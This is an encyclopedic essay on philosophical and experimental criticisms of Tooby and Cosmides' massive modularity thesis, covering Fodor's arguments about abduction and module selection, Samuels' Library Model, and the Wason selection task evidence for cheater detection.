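# Criticisms of John Tooby's massive modularity thesis from Fodor, Buller and deep learning

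## What Tooby and Cosmides claimed about the mind

Massive modularity is the thesis that the human mind, reasoning included, consists largely or wholly of many specialised mechanisms. Its best-known defenders are the anthropologist John Tooby (1952–2023) and the psychologist Leda Cosmides. They held that natural selection built these mechanisms to solve problems that kept recurring in the lives of our hunter-gatherer ancestors, such as finding food, choosing mates and helping relatives. They argued that a mind with only general powers of learning and reasoning could not have kept those ancestors alive.

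Cosmides and Tooby (1987) made an early version of the case in *From Evolution to Behavior*. Tooby and Cosmides (1992) gave the fullest version in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, where they likened the mind to a computer program with "hundreds or thousands of functionally specialized subroutines". In 1995 they instead described it as a "confederation of hundreds or thousands of functionally dedicated computers". The philosopher Richard Samuels (1998) pointed out in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis* that these are different claims. He explained that a specialised program can run on a general-purpose machine, as a word processor runs on a laptop, while a dedicated computer is specialised hardware, like a pocket calculator. He found it unclear which of the two Tooby and Cosmides meant.

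Two philosophers wrote the best-known book-length criticisms. Jerry Fodor, in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), argued that a collection of modules could not do the kind of reasoning in which any belief might be relevant. David Buller, in *Adapting Minds* (2005), disputed the evolutionary arguments and the experiments said to support them, including the evidence for a mechanism that detects cheaters. He also criticized evolutionary psychologists' work on jealousy, mate choice and stepparents. Engineers have since built large neural networks that acquire many skills through one learning procedure, which has reopened the question of general-purpose learning.

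### The standard social science model

Tooby and Cosmides directed their thesis against a view they called the standard social science model. In their reconstruction, the argument for this view starts from a premise they accept, that infants everywhere have the same basic endowment. Adults, however, differ enormously from one society to another, and a constant cannot explain a variable, so the shared endowment cannot be what shapes adult thought. Infants also lack nearly every adult skill, so the skills must come from outside, and the obvious source is the society the child is born into. On this view, human nature is only a "capacity for culture", and the psychologist's job is to find learning processes that can absorb any culture equally well and so are not specialized for any subject matter.

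They thought this reasoning went wrong at an early step. A trait that is absent at birth need not be learned from other people, since teeth also appear after birth. People who share a mental design can also behave differently in different surroundings, just as one program with many branches can produce different results. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz had protested that nobody serious believed in a blank slate. Tooby and Cosmides replied that Geertz's own view, in which the mind is a computer that gets its programs from culture, amounts to the same thing.

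It is unclear how many social scientists ever held the model in this pure form. Tooby and Cosmides conceded that their short sketch did "violence" to real differences among hundreds of positions and left out whole communities of dissenters.

Tooby and Cosmides also denied that the dispute was one of nature against nurture, because every coherent theory of learning assumes some evolved equipment. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner had to assume an inborn capacity for conditioning, just as the linguist Noam Chomsky had to assume one for grammar. Skinner and Chomsky differed over whether the inborn equipment applies to everything or to one kind of problem, and Tooby and Cosmides wanted to ask that question about the whole mind.

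### Two meanings of "module"

Fodor's earlier book, *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), shaped how philosophers use the word "module". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists his nine features of a module. A module handles a restricted subject matter. It is fast, it runs automatically, and its intermediate steps are closed to introspection. Its outputs are "shallow", meaning roughly that they take little computation and are not very specific. It has its own neural circuitry, breaks down in characteristic ways and develops on a regular schedule. The ninth feature, encapsulation, matters most to Fodor. An encapsulated system cannot, while it is working, use information held elsewhere in the same mind. To count as a module, a system needs most of the nine features to an appreciable degree, and encapsulation is nearly required.

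The Müller-Lyer illusion illustrates encapsulation. Two horizontal lines of the same length look unequal when one ends in arrowheads that point inwards and the other in arrowheads that point outwards. They still look unequal after you have measured them and believe they are equal, because the visual system doesn't use that belief.

Fodor thought that perception and language worked like this, but that the processes by which people decide what to believe and do did not. In his sense, massive modularity would mean that reasoning about whom to trust is as sealed off as the perception of line length. Tooby and Cosmides did not mean that. In *Functional Specialization and the Adaptationist Program* (Ermer, Cosmides and Tooby, 2007), they and the psychologist Elsa Ermer call Fodor's criteria "eccentric" and return to what they take to be the original usage in artificial intelligence, where a module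 is simply a program organised to perform a particular function.

They also restrict "function" to a biological sense. The function of an evolved mechanism is the effect that caused its genetic basis to spread, at the expense of alternatives, in ancestral populations. Being useful today does not make an effect a function. In *Toward Mapping the Evolved Functional Organization of Mind and Brain*, Tooby and Cosmides (2000) therefore deny that there could be an evolved module for reading or playing Go, however well some people do either. A functional module, then, is any mechanism that natural selection organised to do a particular job.

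One of their examples is the system people use to explain behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires. Cues such as self-propelled motion switch it on, so it normally responds to people and stays off around rocks. Ermer and colleagues remark that this is appropriate, because attributing mental states does not help predict a rockslide. The system need not be encapsulated, since it could draw on memories of a person's past conduct, or on anything else in the mind, and still be a functional module. Samuels noted that evolutionary psychologists as a group do not require their modules to be encapsulated.

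Someone can therefore agree with Fodor that reasoning is unencapsulated and still hold that functional modules carry it out. Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in Cognition*, complain that much of the criticism of massive modularity is misdirected, because evolutionary psychologists talked about modules on account of functional specialisation.

### Three arguments against a general-purpose mind

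Tooby and Cosmides based part of their case on the engineering principle that when two problems need different solutions, one device for both will usually solve each less well than two separate devices would. Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, illustrate this with vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. A monkey should climb a tree to escape a leopard, look up or dive into the bushes for an eagle, and stand on its hind legs and search the grass for a snake. If the monkeys had only one alarm call, those hearing it would not know which of these to do.

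That makes specialisation likely, but Cosmides and Tooby went further and claimed that a mind containing only general-purpose mechanisms could not have evolved even in principle. They argued that any proposed design of the mind must at least be able to solve the problems our ancestors solved, since otherwise we would not be here. They then gave three reasons why a purely general design would fail.

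A creature that learns by trial and error needs something that counts as an error. Natural selection favors designs according to their fitness, meaning how much a design contributes to its own spread through the reproduction of its bearer and the bearer's kin. To behave adaptively, a general learner would need a single standard of success that tracks fitness in every part of life, and Cosmides and Tooby argue that none exists.

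Suppose a general learner has somehow discovered that sex with close relatives lowers fitness. If it concludes that it should avoid relatives altogether, it goes wrong, because refusing to help close kin also lowers fitness. It should avoid a brother as a mate but help him as kin, and nothing in a subject-neutral procedure determines when each rule applies. Tooby and Cosmides conclude that a mind needs as many specialised mechanisms as there are domains whose standards of success cannot be reduced to one another.

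Ermer and colleagues call this the "Stoppit" problem, after a Gary Larson cartoon about an aerosol spray that stops dripping taps, taxis, crying babies and charging elephants. Stopping all of these is not a single task. They argue that choosing well isn't either, because a good mate has little in common with a good lunch. In an essay that predates his book, Buller (2000) takes the crucial step in the argument to be the premise that no single mechanism could solve such different problems.

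Tooby and Cosmides argued that a mechanism with no built-in content faces a combinatorial explosion. It has no rules about what is relevant and no favoured hypotheses to try first, so it must examine every alternative it can represent. The number of alternatives grows exponentially with the complexity of the problem.

If a plan has ten steps with ten options at each, there are 10¹⁰, or ten billion, possible plans. A mind that checked a thousand plans every second would need almost 116 days to check them all, and an eleventh step would increase that to more than three years. If specialised knowledge leaves only two options worth considering at each of the original ten steps, the number of plans falls to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the search takes about a second.

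Ermer and colleagues also reject compromise designs, saying that adding a few "constraints" to a general system will not make it workable. By the same arithmetic, a constraint that rules out one option in ten at every step still leaves 9¹⁰ plans, or about 3.5 billion. On their view, even a specialised mechanism must leave very few choices open if it is to reach a decision in time for it to matter.

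**Clueless environments.** A general-purpose learner can know only what its procedures can extract from the evidence of one lifetime. But some relationships that affect fitness leave no usable evidence in that time. A mechanism that responds correctly to them must have got its information from another source, and Tooby and Cosmides say the only other source is natural selection.

Ermer and colleagues use diet in pregnancy as an example. Plants defend themselves with toxins, toxin-producing bacteria colonise butchered meat, and some substances that an adult liver handles easily can damage an embryo. They argue that a woman in an ancestral environment would have struggled to learn this from experience. She swallowed thousands of compounds every day, and pregnancies fail for many reasons, often so early that nobody notices. If her child was born with a defect, she might blame something she ate,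 but she might equally blame an injury, a curse or the sight of a water buffalo, and a learner with no prior assumptions would have to consider them all. Even a woman who suspected food would not know how much nourishment to give up for how much safety.

Heritable differences in what women would eat while pregnant affected how many healthy children they had, and over thousands of generations the more successful designs became standard. According to Ermer and colleagues, the result is pregnancy sickness. The threshold for food aversion drops while the embryo is most vulnerable, causing nausea and vomiting at foods the woman normally likes, and rises again once calories become the more pressing need. She avoids the danger without having learned that it exists. Ermer and colleagues take this account from the biologist Margie Profet and from later work by Samuel Flaxman and Paul Sherman.

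In the 1994 chapter's second example, other people make matters worse. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that a tendency to help relatives can spread when C < rB, where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the relative, both counted in reproductive terms, and r is their degree of relatedness. For full siblings, r is ½. If helping her brother would cost a girl 2 units, by Hamilton's rule she should help only if he gains more than 4. Her brother does best if she helps whenever he gains more than 1, which is half her cost. Their mother, equally related to both, does best if the girl helps whenever he gains more than 2. If the benefit is 3, both of them will urge her to help, though by Hamilton's rule she should not. The girl cannot see the fitness consequences for herself, and selection has shaped the people around her to teach her something else.

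### How far the conclusion reaches

These arguments support two strong conclusions. The weaker of the two is that general-purpose mechanisms cannot be sufficient by themselves, which Cosmides and Tooby say is true in principle. This is consistent with a mind that has a few specialised drives and aversions and uses one powerful general learner for everything else.

Massive modularity is the stronger claim that specialised mechanisms make up most or all of the mind. Tooby and Cosmides (2015) restated the social sciences' standard model as the view that the mind consists "predominantly" of general-purpose mechanisms. Because that view allows for some specialised mechanisms, they need the stronger claim to refute it.

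Ermer and colleagues argue against researchers who accept the first conclusion but resist the second on the grounds that a careful scientist should assume as little specialisation as possible. They answer that selection favours designs that work better, whether or not those designs are simpler, so rival designs should be compared by how well they would have solved ancestral problems. They recommend taking one such problem and listing everything a mechanism would have to do to solve it well. They say that most of the adaptive problems they know of require "a lot" of specialisation. In their view, no single mechanism could produce both pregnancy sickness and a sensible choice of mate and be an elegant solution to either problem.

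Neither conclusion rules out general-purpose mechanisms. The 1994 chapter allows that some may exist, provided they sit among specialised ones that supply the content they lack. Ermer and colleagues think the mind probably contains several programs that apply across subjects. They regard these as functionally specialised too, because a program can have a definite evolved job even if that job is not tied to one subject.

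Cosmides and Tooby make their largest concession in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence* (2001), which separates "dedicated" intelligence, the ability to solve a fixed set of problems, from "improvisational" intelligence, the ability to devise solutions to new ones. They accept that people have both, and suggest that the improvisational kind might come from bundling many dedicated programs together and adding machinery to regulate how information that is true only temporarily or conditionally interacts with the rest of the mind. They call it a profound puzzle how improvisational intelligence could evolve, or work at all.

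## Can a mind made of modules reason across subjects?

People often connect facts from unrelated subjects, and Fodor thought that no collection of modules could explain how they do it. In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way*, he mainly criticized *How the Mind Works* (1997), in which the psychologist Steven Pinker popularized a view close to Tooby and Cosmides'. Pinker replied at length in *So How Does the Mind Work?* (2005).

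### Abduction

Fodor's first argument concerns abduction, or inference to the best explanation, in which any belief may turn out to be relevant. In Pinker's example, your definition of art may depend on whether every culture makes art, which may depend on how old art is, which may depend on radiocarbon dates for cave paintings. A revision to the physics of radioactive decay could therefore alter your view of what art is.

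Some properties that matter in abduction, such as simplicity, also depend on what else a person believes. In Fodor's example, the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates your plans if you meant to sail to Chicago, but not if you meant to drive. The thought is the same in both cases, so you cannot tell from the thought alone how much it complicates your plans.

The argument then runs as follows:

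1. People form many of their beliefs by abduction, so their conclusions can depend on anything they know and on properties of the whole belief system.
2. An encapsulated module can use only its input and its own store of information.
3. So no encapsulated module can perform abduction.
4. So the reasoning that settles what people believe is not the work of encapsulated modules.

The last step also assumes that many encapsulated modules working together could not do what none of them can do alone. The first premise is open to dispute too, since people might be much worse at abduction than Fodor supposed.

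Fodor conceded that the problem would be manageable if the mind consisted of modules, because a system that can consult very little information has very little to search. Dan Sperber, who defends massive modularity, concluded in *In defense of massive modularity* (2001) that Fodor's new arguments counted, on the whole, in its favour. His conclusion is understandable, because if nobody knows how a computer could search everything a person believes, a theory in which no part of the mind has to do so has an advantage.

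### A limit on computational psychology

Fodor had spent much of his career defending the idea that thinking is computation. On his account, a computation responds only to the form of the representations it works on, meaning their parts and their arrangement. A machine can infer "B" from "A" and "if A then B" by form alone. *What Computations (Still, Still) Can't Do* (Wilson, 2004) quotes Fodor's comparison with spelling. You can see how a word is spelled without looking outside it, but you have to look outside a belief to see whether it is relevant to something else or makes your other beliefs simpler.

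A computer could avoid this by treating the whole belief system as one enormous representation, but it would then have to process everything the person knows each time, which Fodor thought implausible. The difficulty therefore affects any theory on which the mind is this kind of computer, whether or not it has modules. Fodor advised psychologists to work on vision and language and leave abduction alone: "Wait until someone has a good idea." In *How the mind works* (2006), he still described the success of cognitive science as largely the discovery of things we didn't know we didn't know.

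Fodor's argument does not support the general-purpose learner that Tooby and Cosmides rejected. Like them, he doubted that an ordinary computer could search through everything that might matter, but he thought modules did not solve the problem.

Wilson disputes both halves of the supposed conflict. He argues that computation is less local than Fodor thought, because a shape counts as a symbol only within a particular system, and "B" follows only if that system has the relevant rule. Fodor could probably accept this and reply that, once the system is fixed, each step still depends only on the form of the symbols it processes. Wilson's other objection seems stronger. Even if rational people should prefer simple theories, this does not show that their minds are sensitive to the simplicity of everything they believe.

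Pinker similarly objects that Fodor took most of his examples from the history of science, where thousands of people pool their results over centuries and later historians leave out the false starts. A person using common sense has one brain and a few seconds. Fodor replied that human cognition probably did not change radically a few hundred years ago. Pinker calls this a non sequitur, because he was comparing one mind with a whole institution, not modern minds with earlier ones. Fodor's reply has some merit, since someone with an ordinary brain had to notice each distant connection. But noticing one occasionally is much easier than being sensitive to all of them.

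Fodor also considered whether people merely approximate abduction with rules of thumb. He thought choosing the right rule would raise the same difficulty. If you can't tell whether to buy potato futures, you might do what Jones advises, but how far you should trust him depends on everything you believe about him. Pinker replies that this assumes people choose well. During the dot-com bubble, people invested on the advice of brothers-in-law, confident strangers on the telephone and glossy brochures. If human reasoning fails in the same ways as rules of thumb, a theory of reasoning has less to explain.

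Pinker's other reply is that some computers can respond to global properties through local steps. In a constraint-satisfaction network, each node stands for a possible belief and has a value for how likely it is to be true. Linked nodes raise each other's values if their beliefs are compatible and lower them if they are incompatible. The network runs until the values settle. One such network interprets the Necker cube, a line drawing that people can see as a cube in two ways. Its nodes stand for possible beliefs such as "corner A is closer than corner B". Each node responds only to the nodes linked to it, yet the network settles on one consistent cube.

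This shows that local processing can produce global consistency, which undermines the assumption behind step 4. It doesn't show that the method would work for everything a person believes. The cube needs only a few links, and the designer knew which ones to include. A network for a whole mind would need a path from radioactive decay to art, or a way to make one when it mattered, and that is much of what Fodor wanted explained. Pinker allows that all the current models may fail, and claims only that Fodor has found no reason in principle why they must. Large neural networks have since provided a practical test of the question.

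### The input problem

In *Fodor Encapsulated*, a review of Fodor's book, Collins (2001) calls the Swiss army knife the governing metaphor of evolutionary psychology. A knife has an owner who chooses which blade to open. Fodor's second argument is that a mind made of modules also needs something to choose which module to use, and that this cannot be just another specialised module.

Suppose one module reasons about social exchanges and another about threats. A neighbour borrows your boat, and the next morning you find fish on your doorstep. The fish could be payment, a present, an apology for damage or a hint that he will want the boat again. The first module should run only if this is an exchange, but you can't tell whether it is from the smell or shape of the fish. Some mechanism has to classify the situation before either module can run. That mechanism must handle exchanges, threats and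 much else, so it is less specialised than either module.

If each module had its own mechanism for recognising suitable inputs, something would still have to determine what reaches that mechanism, which starts a regress. Fodor thought the regress could end only in a mechanism that accepts inputs of every kind or in cues that the senses detect directly. The first would mean that the mind is not modular throughout. On the second, he wrote that nobody had any idea what it takes to work out which events are social exchanges.

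Pinker answers by citing Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, who showed in 1944 that people automatically see certain moving shapes as agents trying to help or hurt one another. But exchange involves more than helping, because one person gets a benefit on condition that they meet a requirement, and that condition can't be seen in the shapes' motion. Pinker accepts that motion is not the main cue. He suggests that the exchange system gets its input from other systems, including one that infers people's goals from their behaviour, and that some of these may supply many reasoning systems at once.

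That grants Fodor part of his conclusion, since a system that supplies many others is less specialised than they are. Cosmides and Tooby had already allowed for such systems. The remaining question is whether recognising an exchange takes full abduction or only a fallible guess. You might guess from a few cues: the neighbour asked for the boat, he is not a relative, and the fish came soon afterwards. You would sometimes be wrong, as people are when they mistake presents for payments.

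Pinker also cites Clark Barrett, who compares modules to enzymes. An enzyme floats among many kinds of molecule and acts only on those that fit it, so the cell needs no sorter to deliver them. Specialised programs could likewise draw on a common pool of information and act on whatever matched their requirements. Barrett and Kurzban similarly hold that each module has its own input criteria. This would remove the need for a separate mechanism to select the module, but it would not explain how the fish came to be represented in the pool as "a benefit given in return for another", the form the exchange module needs.

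*The Mind Almost Works That Way* offers another answer, that natural selection has already done the abductive reasoning. One of its examples is dead reckoning, in which an animal tracks its position from its own movements. Desert ants use it to walk straight home after wandering far over bare ground in search of food. Selection can build the right assumptions into an ant because getting home is the same problem every day. It is harder to see how selection could have built in the assumptions needed to connect radioactive decay to art.

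### Bundled programs and scope syntax

Cosmides and Tooby themselves suggest that improvisational intelligence might come from a bundle of dedicated programs. Such programs "cannot, by their nature" improvise individually, but a larger bundle can solve a wider range of problems. Cosmides and Tooby call the machinery that regulates temporary and conditional information a scope syntax.

Suppose a neighbour who is often wrong tells you that the bridge is down. If your mind stored "the bridge is down" as a plain fact, every program that dealt with travel would act on it, but if your mind ignored the remark, you might drive into a river. A mind with a scope syntax could store the claim with a label such as "according to the neighbour, this morning". Its programs could then use the claim to plan a second route, or to predict which way the neighbour will go, without treating it as true everywhere.

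Scope labels, which record where a piece of information holds, would let specialised programs share information about passing circumstances without introducing errors into one another. Any mind that improvises needs something of the kind. But the labels don't address Fodor's problem, which is how the mind picks out, from everything else the person knows, the few beliefs that bear on the task at hand.

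In *On Fodor's Problem*, Peter Carruthers makes the more specific proposal that sentences of natural language combine the outputs of different modules, so that one sentence can join a thought about colour with a thought about shape. He adds that people could judge which explanation is best by adapting the principles they already use to interpret and assess what others tell them.

The psychologists Dan Chiappe and Russell Gardner doubt that evolved programs can cope with new problems. *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity* (Pietraszewski and Wertz, 2021) reproduces a 2012 exchange in which Chiappe and Gardner objected that one cannot rely on a new problem resembling an old one closely enough to trigger a module with a suitable response, so people sometimes have to think. Barrett and Kurzban replied that deliberate thinking evolved too, and that evolutionary analysis should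 help to explain it. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks evolution produces only reflexes, but it does not specify which mechanisms produce deliberate thinking.

### Fodor's answers to the case for modules

Tooby and Cosmides objected that a general learner would lack a single standard of success. Fodor answered that true belief could serve as one. A false belief about food and a false belief about a rival are errors in the same sense, and he saw nothing in biology to suggest that cognition has any function other than arriving at the truth.

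Pinker lists reasons to doubt that the mind is designed for truth alone. Finding the truth takes time and energy, beliefs can show loyalty to a group or advertise cleverness, and people who believe their own lies tell them better. Learning also depends on assumptions that can fail, such as the assumption that anyone you grow up with is your sibling. These reasons do not rule out a general learner that uses truth as a standard.

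The bigger gap in Fodor's answer is that true beliefs don't determine what a person wants. A girl could know exactly who her brother is and the consequences of each choice, and still need something that makes helping him attractive and mating with him repellent. Fodor could add inborn desires, which would fit a mind with some specialised motives and a general reasoner, but not one whose reasoning is specialised too.

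His answer to the argument from clueless environments was that it supports innate information, not separate mechanisms. If nobody can learn a fact in one lifetime, the mind may need to contain it from the start, but a general-purpose mechanism could still use it. Samuels developed this idea in his 1998 paper as the Library Model, in which one reasoner consults many innate bodies of information on different subjects, much as a reader in a library uses books on botany and on law. He argued that the evidence and arguments for massive modularity often fit this design equally well.

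The same answer applies to much of the argument from combinatorial explosion. Pinker points out that people predict how a rock will fall from its size and shape without considering its opinions, which saves them from considering countless useless possibilities. A specialised mechanism could restrict the search in this way, but so could knowledge learned from a book about rocks.

The Library Model is less convincing for pregnancy sickness. The account that Ermer and colleagues defend involves a threshold that shifts during pregnancy, and a woman who feels sick at the smell of meat is not consulting a fact about toxins. The model also has a difficulty that Fodor would recognise. A reader who can use any book must still find the right one, and when a problem crosses subjects, deciding which books are relevant again requires abduction.

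Fodor also denied that a mind shaped by selection would have to be modular. He even questioned whether selection had shaped human cognition much at all, since a small change in an ape's brain might have had very large psychological effects. Pinker replies that a small change might make a brain more complex, but is very unlikely to make it better at avoiding toxins or building alliances. This is a good reason to think that selection was at work, but it doesn't show whether selection built a few general mechanisms or many specialised ones.

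Willem Frankenhuis and Annemie Ploeger reviewed this part of the dispute in *Evolutionary Psychology Versus Fodor* (2007) and concluded that Cosmides and Tooby's arguments are strong and that Fodor dismissed them too easily. That seems right for motivation, where true belief is not enough, but it is less clear for reasoning, where the Library Model remains a serious alternative.

### Does a wider definition answer Fodor?

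Functional modules need not be encapsulated, so the argument from abduction does not apply to them directly. Pinker complains that Fodor recognised this wider sense of "module" and then went back to attacking "more or less encapsulated" processors. The subsystems Pinker proposes favour some kinds of information but are not closed to others, and he counts only about two dozen emotions and reasoning faculties.

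Some defenders of massive modularity keep encapsulation. Carruthers describes modules as functional parts of the mind whose processes are "significantly encapsulated", and the philosophers Woodward and Cowie attribute encapsulation to the modules of evolutionary psychology in general. Fodor's argument has much less force against Tooby and Cosmides than against Carruthers, who has to explain how such modules combine their results.

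If massive modularity means only that the mind has many functional parts, however, then Fodor never denied it. Pietraszewski and Wertz quote his 1983 book, in which he took it for granted that cognition involves many parts with different functions, and kept the name "modularity" for "something more tendentious".

Pietraszewski and Wertz call the claim "boringly axiomatic", because anyone who accepts Darwin and thinks the mind is physical should expect it to consist of evolved functions, their by-products and random noise. They blame the long dispute on people confusing two descriptions of the mind, one of a person who has beliefs and makes decisions and the other of mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs. They argue that encapsulation makes sense only in the first description, where it means separation from a central "you". In the second, they say, there is no place where everything the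 organism knows comes together, so every mechanism is equally encapsulated.

That last step is doubtful because, even if no mechanism has access to everything, some have access to much more than others. Far more of what you know can change your opinion of a neighbour than can change how long a line looks, and we can describe this difference without mentioning a central self. *Making sense of the modularity debate* (Egeland, 2024) notes that Fodor himself seems to be discussing mechanisms in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way*. Pietraszewski and Wertz also require that a proposed set of mechanisms, if built, would produce the behaviour we observe without help from a hidden agent. By that standard, defenders of functional modules still have to explain how people connect one subject with another.

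Egeland mainly objects that most participants in the modularity debate were arguing about whether mental mechanisms are domain-specific. Pietraszewski and Wertz cite Barrett and Kurzban for the wider definition of a module, but Barrett and Kurzban hold that functional specialisation necessarily makes a module domain-specific. Pietraszewski and Wertz themselves reject "domain-general" designs as inadequate. Egeland accuses them of switching between the uncontroversial claim that the mind has evolved functions and the contested claim that each function covers a narrow subject.

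He uses the Price equation, a standard equation in evolutionary biology, to show that the second claim does not follow from natural selection. In its simplified form, the equation is Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄, where z is the value of a trait, w is an individual's fitness and a bar marks an average. If taller individuals tend to leave more offspring, the covariance between fitness and height is positive and average height rises. With a few further assumptions, biologists can derive Hamilton's rule from this equation, but they cannot derive the conclusion that minds consist of domain-specific mechanisms, because the equation applies equally to traits that help with one problem and traits that help with many.

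The wider definition therefore protects the thesis from Fodor's first argument only by making it something he already believed. To disagree with him about reasoning, Tooby and Cosmides need the claim about domain-specificity, which has to be tested against evidence. Egeland points to the finding that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, as one would expect if a general ability contributes to them all. A theory of many independent mechanisms needs another explanation for this pattern.

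## Do people have a module for detecting cheaters?

The best-known experimental evidence for specialised reasoning comes from a four-card puzzle. The psychologist Peter Wason devised it in the 1960s to test whether people naturally look for cases that would prove a rule wrong. Cosmides used it to argue that people have an evolved mechanism for catching cheaters. Fodor and Buller thought her results had a simpler explanation.

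### The Wason selection task

Cosmides and Tooby (2008), in *Can a General Deontic Logic Capture the Facts of Human Moral Reasoning?*, give an example about an imaginary illness. A doctor believes that anyone who has Ebbinghaus disease will be forgetful. You have four cards, one for each of four patients. One side shows whether the patient has the disease, and the other shows whether the patient is forgetful. The sides you can see read:

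- has Ebbinghaus disease
- does not have Ebbinghaus disease
- is forgetful
- is not forgetful

Which cards must you turn over to find out whether any of these patients breaks the doctor's rule?

Only a patient who has the disease and is not forgetful would break the rule. You therefore have to turn over "has Ebbinghaus disease" and "is not forgetful", because either could be that patient's card. The other two cards are irrelevant, because a patient who doesn't have the disease or who is forgetful can't break the rule. Only 26% of undergraduates chose exactly the two right cards. Most chose "has Ebbinghaus disease", either alone or with "is forgetful".

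Psychologists write the rule as "if P then Q", so the correct choice is P and not-Q. The doctor's rule is indicative, meaning that it describes how things are. *Adaptive specializations, social exchange, and the evolution of human intelligence* (Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby, 2010) reports that only 5–30% of people answer correctly on indicative rules. People know what would break such a rule. Cosmides and Tooby gave some participants a rule that people who go into Boston take the subway, and told them that someone who went there by cab would break it. Still, only about a quarter chose the right cards.

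### Social contracts

Two people who exchange favours can both gain, but someone who accepts favours and never returns them gains more. Natural selection would therefore eliminate a tendency to trade favours with non-relatives, unless those who had it could recognise cheaters and stop dealing with them. Cosmides and Tooby developed this reasoning into social contract theory, an account of what a mind needs to exchange favours.

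A social contract is a rule of the form "if you take the benefit, you must meet the requirement". A cheater is someone who intentionally takes the benefit without meeting the requirement. A mechanism for finding cheaters should therefore check people who took the benefit and people who did not meet the requirement. When the contract is worded in the usual way, these are the P and not-Q cards, so people should seem much better at logic.

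They do. In one experiment, 73% of participants correctly checked a rule that beer drinkers must be over 19. In studies of an abstract rule about letters and numbers, an average of 4% answered correctly. Cosmides and colleagues report that 65–80% of people usually answer correctly when the rule is a social contract. They found that people do just as well with unfamiliar contracts, such as an offer of cassava root to anyone who gets a facial tattoo.

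Cosmides also tried to separate cheating from logically breaking a rule. In her story, the elders of an island allow men to eat cassava root, an aphrodisiac, only if they have the facial tattoo that shows they are married. One group read that a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo. Another group read the reverse, that a man who has a tattoo eats cassava root. Taken literally, only a tattooed man who doesn't eat the root breaks this second rule. Yet 67% of the second group chose the man eating cassava root and the man with no tattoo, compared with 75% of the first group. Cosmides concluded that they were looking for cheaters and ignoring the logic of the sentence.

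### Fodor and Buller on logical form

Rules about what is required or permitted, such as who may drink beer, are called deontic. In *Why we are so good at catching cheaters*, Fodor (2000) argued that deontic and indicative rules differ in structure as well as subject matter. On his analysis, an indicative rule means that Q is true if P is. A deontic rule requires Q, and the "if P" part only specifies who has to comply. If you read that people under 18 are required to drink coke, you immediately think of anyone drinking something else, which corresponds to the not-Q card. People would then do better on deontic rules whether or not they had a mechanism for detecting cheaters. Fodor called the apparent effect of cheating a "materials artifact", meaning that it resulted from which rules the experimenters had chosen to compare.

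Buller took up this argument in 2005 and renamed the content effect a "logic effect". He supported it by asking what follows when someone denies each kind of rule. He says that if you deny that your flight is cancelled if it's snowing in Chicago, you imply that it is snowing there and the flight is still on. If you deny that drivers must have a licence, you don't imply that anyone is driving. The first claim is doubtful, since you could reject the connection between snow and cancellation without knowing whether it is snowing. But Fodor's explanation doesn't depend on that claim, because it only requires that deontic wording draw attention to the not-Q card.

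Buller also argued that people did poorly on indicative rules because the experimenters chose arbitrary ones. He cited studies in which 69–90% of people answered correctly when an indicative rule expressed a practical relationship. Cosmides and Tooby reply that familiar content is not enough. Only 26% solved the problem about the disease, and only 35% of Harvard undergraduates correctly checked a rule that people who eat hot chili peppers drink cold beer. Given both sets of results, the gap between the two kinds of rule must depend partly on which indicative rule the experimenter picks.

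Buller explained the reversed rule about cassava root differently. He argued that the story makes clear what the elders want and the reversed sentence makes no sense in it, so people mentally repair the sentence, just as they understand "all is not lost" to mean that not all is lost. They then apply ordinary logic to the repaired rule. Cosmides and Tooby object that their own theory predicted this and that Buller offers no mechanism for the repair. He does leave the mechanism vague, but the participants had just read why the elders made the rule, and a general ability to understand stories might have been enough to repair it.

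### Comparing one deontic rule with another

If Fodor and Buller are right, people should do well on deontic rules of every kind. Cosmides, Tooby and colleagues replied in *Detecting cheaters* (2005) that experiments had contradicted this prediction for fifteen years. Buller's article focused on reversed rules and on comparisons between deontic and indicative rules. It did not discuss the experiments that compared social contracts with other deontic rules.

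Beaman (2002), in *Why are we good at detecting cheaters?*, tested Fodor's proposal by adding words such as "it is a requirement that" to two rules, one about letters and numbers and the other about what people under 18 drink in a pub. The percentages show how many participants chose the not-Q card.

| Rule | Without requirement wording | With requirement wording |
|---|---|---|
| A card with a vowel has an even number on the back | 25% | 40% |
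| A person under 18 drinks coke in this pub | 65% | 90% |

The deontic wording made a difference of 15 points for the vowel rule and 25 for the drinking rule, so Fodor was right that wording matters. Changing the subject from vowels to drinking made a bigger difference, 40 points without the deontic wording and 50 with it. Cosmides and Tooby (2008), in *When Falsification Strikes*, add that people choose the not-Q card about half the time even on familiar indicative rules, so the 40% for the deontic vowel rule is not high. But the two subjects differ in more than whether a benefit is at stake, because most people know the law on underage drinking and can easily picture someone breaking it.

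Cosmides and Tooby then used Fodor's own example, a requirement that anyone under 18 drink coke, and changed only the drink on the not-Q card. When the card read "beer", 75.8% of people chose it (25 of 33), compared with 53.1% (17 of 32) when it read "milk". They argue that people see beer, but not milk, as a privilege reserved for adults. Fodor's account gives no reason for a difference, since the rule was the same. The result is not very secure, though, because groups this small would show a gap of that size by chance roughly one time in eighteen if the drink made no difference. Again, only the beer version resembles a real law.

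An experiment with invented laws avoids that problem. Cosmides and colleagues told participants about a tribe whose elders require people to tie red volcanic rock around one ankle when they do a certain activity. The activity differed across three versions, each with 25 participants. When the law applied to going out at night, 80% chose the right cards, compared with 52% for staying at home and 44% for taking out the garbage. All three laws are deontic, but students regard only going out as a treat.

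Fodor replied in a 2008 comment that anyone could have predicted this, because people take more interest in the requirements for things they might want to do. Cosmides and Tooby respond that people do equally well on contracts about potatoes or ostrich eggshells, which few students want. Performance depends on whether the character in the story wants them. This is a good answer to Fodor's suggestion, and it is hard to see how he could explain the pattern by logical form alone.

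People reasoned more easily about taking out the garbage when the story presented it as dangerous and the rock as protection, and 72% answered correctly. Cosmides and Tooby attribute this to a separate mechanism for reasoning about precautions. Critics had used people's success with safety rules as evidence of one general ability to reason about deontic rules, but results with the original garbage law show that such an ability, if it exists, often fails.

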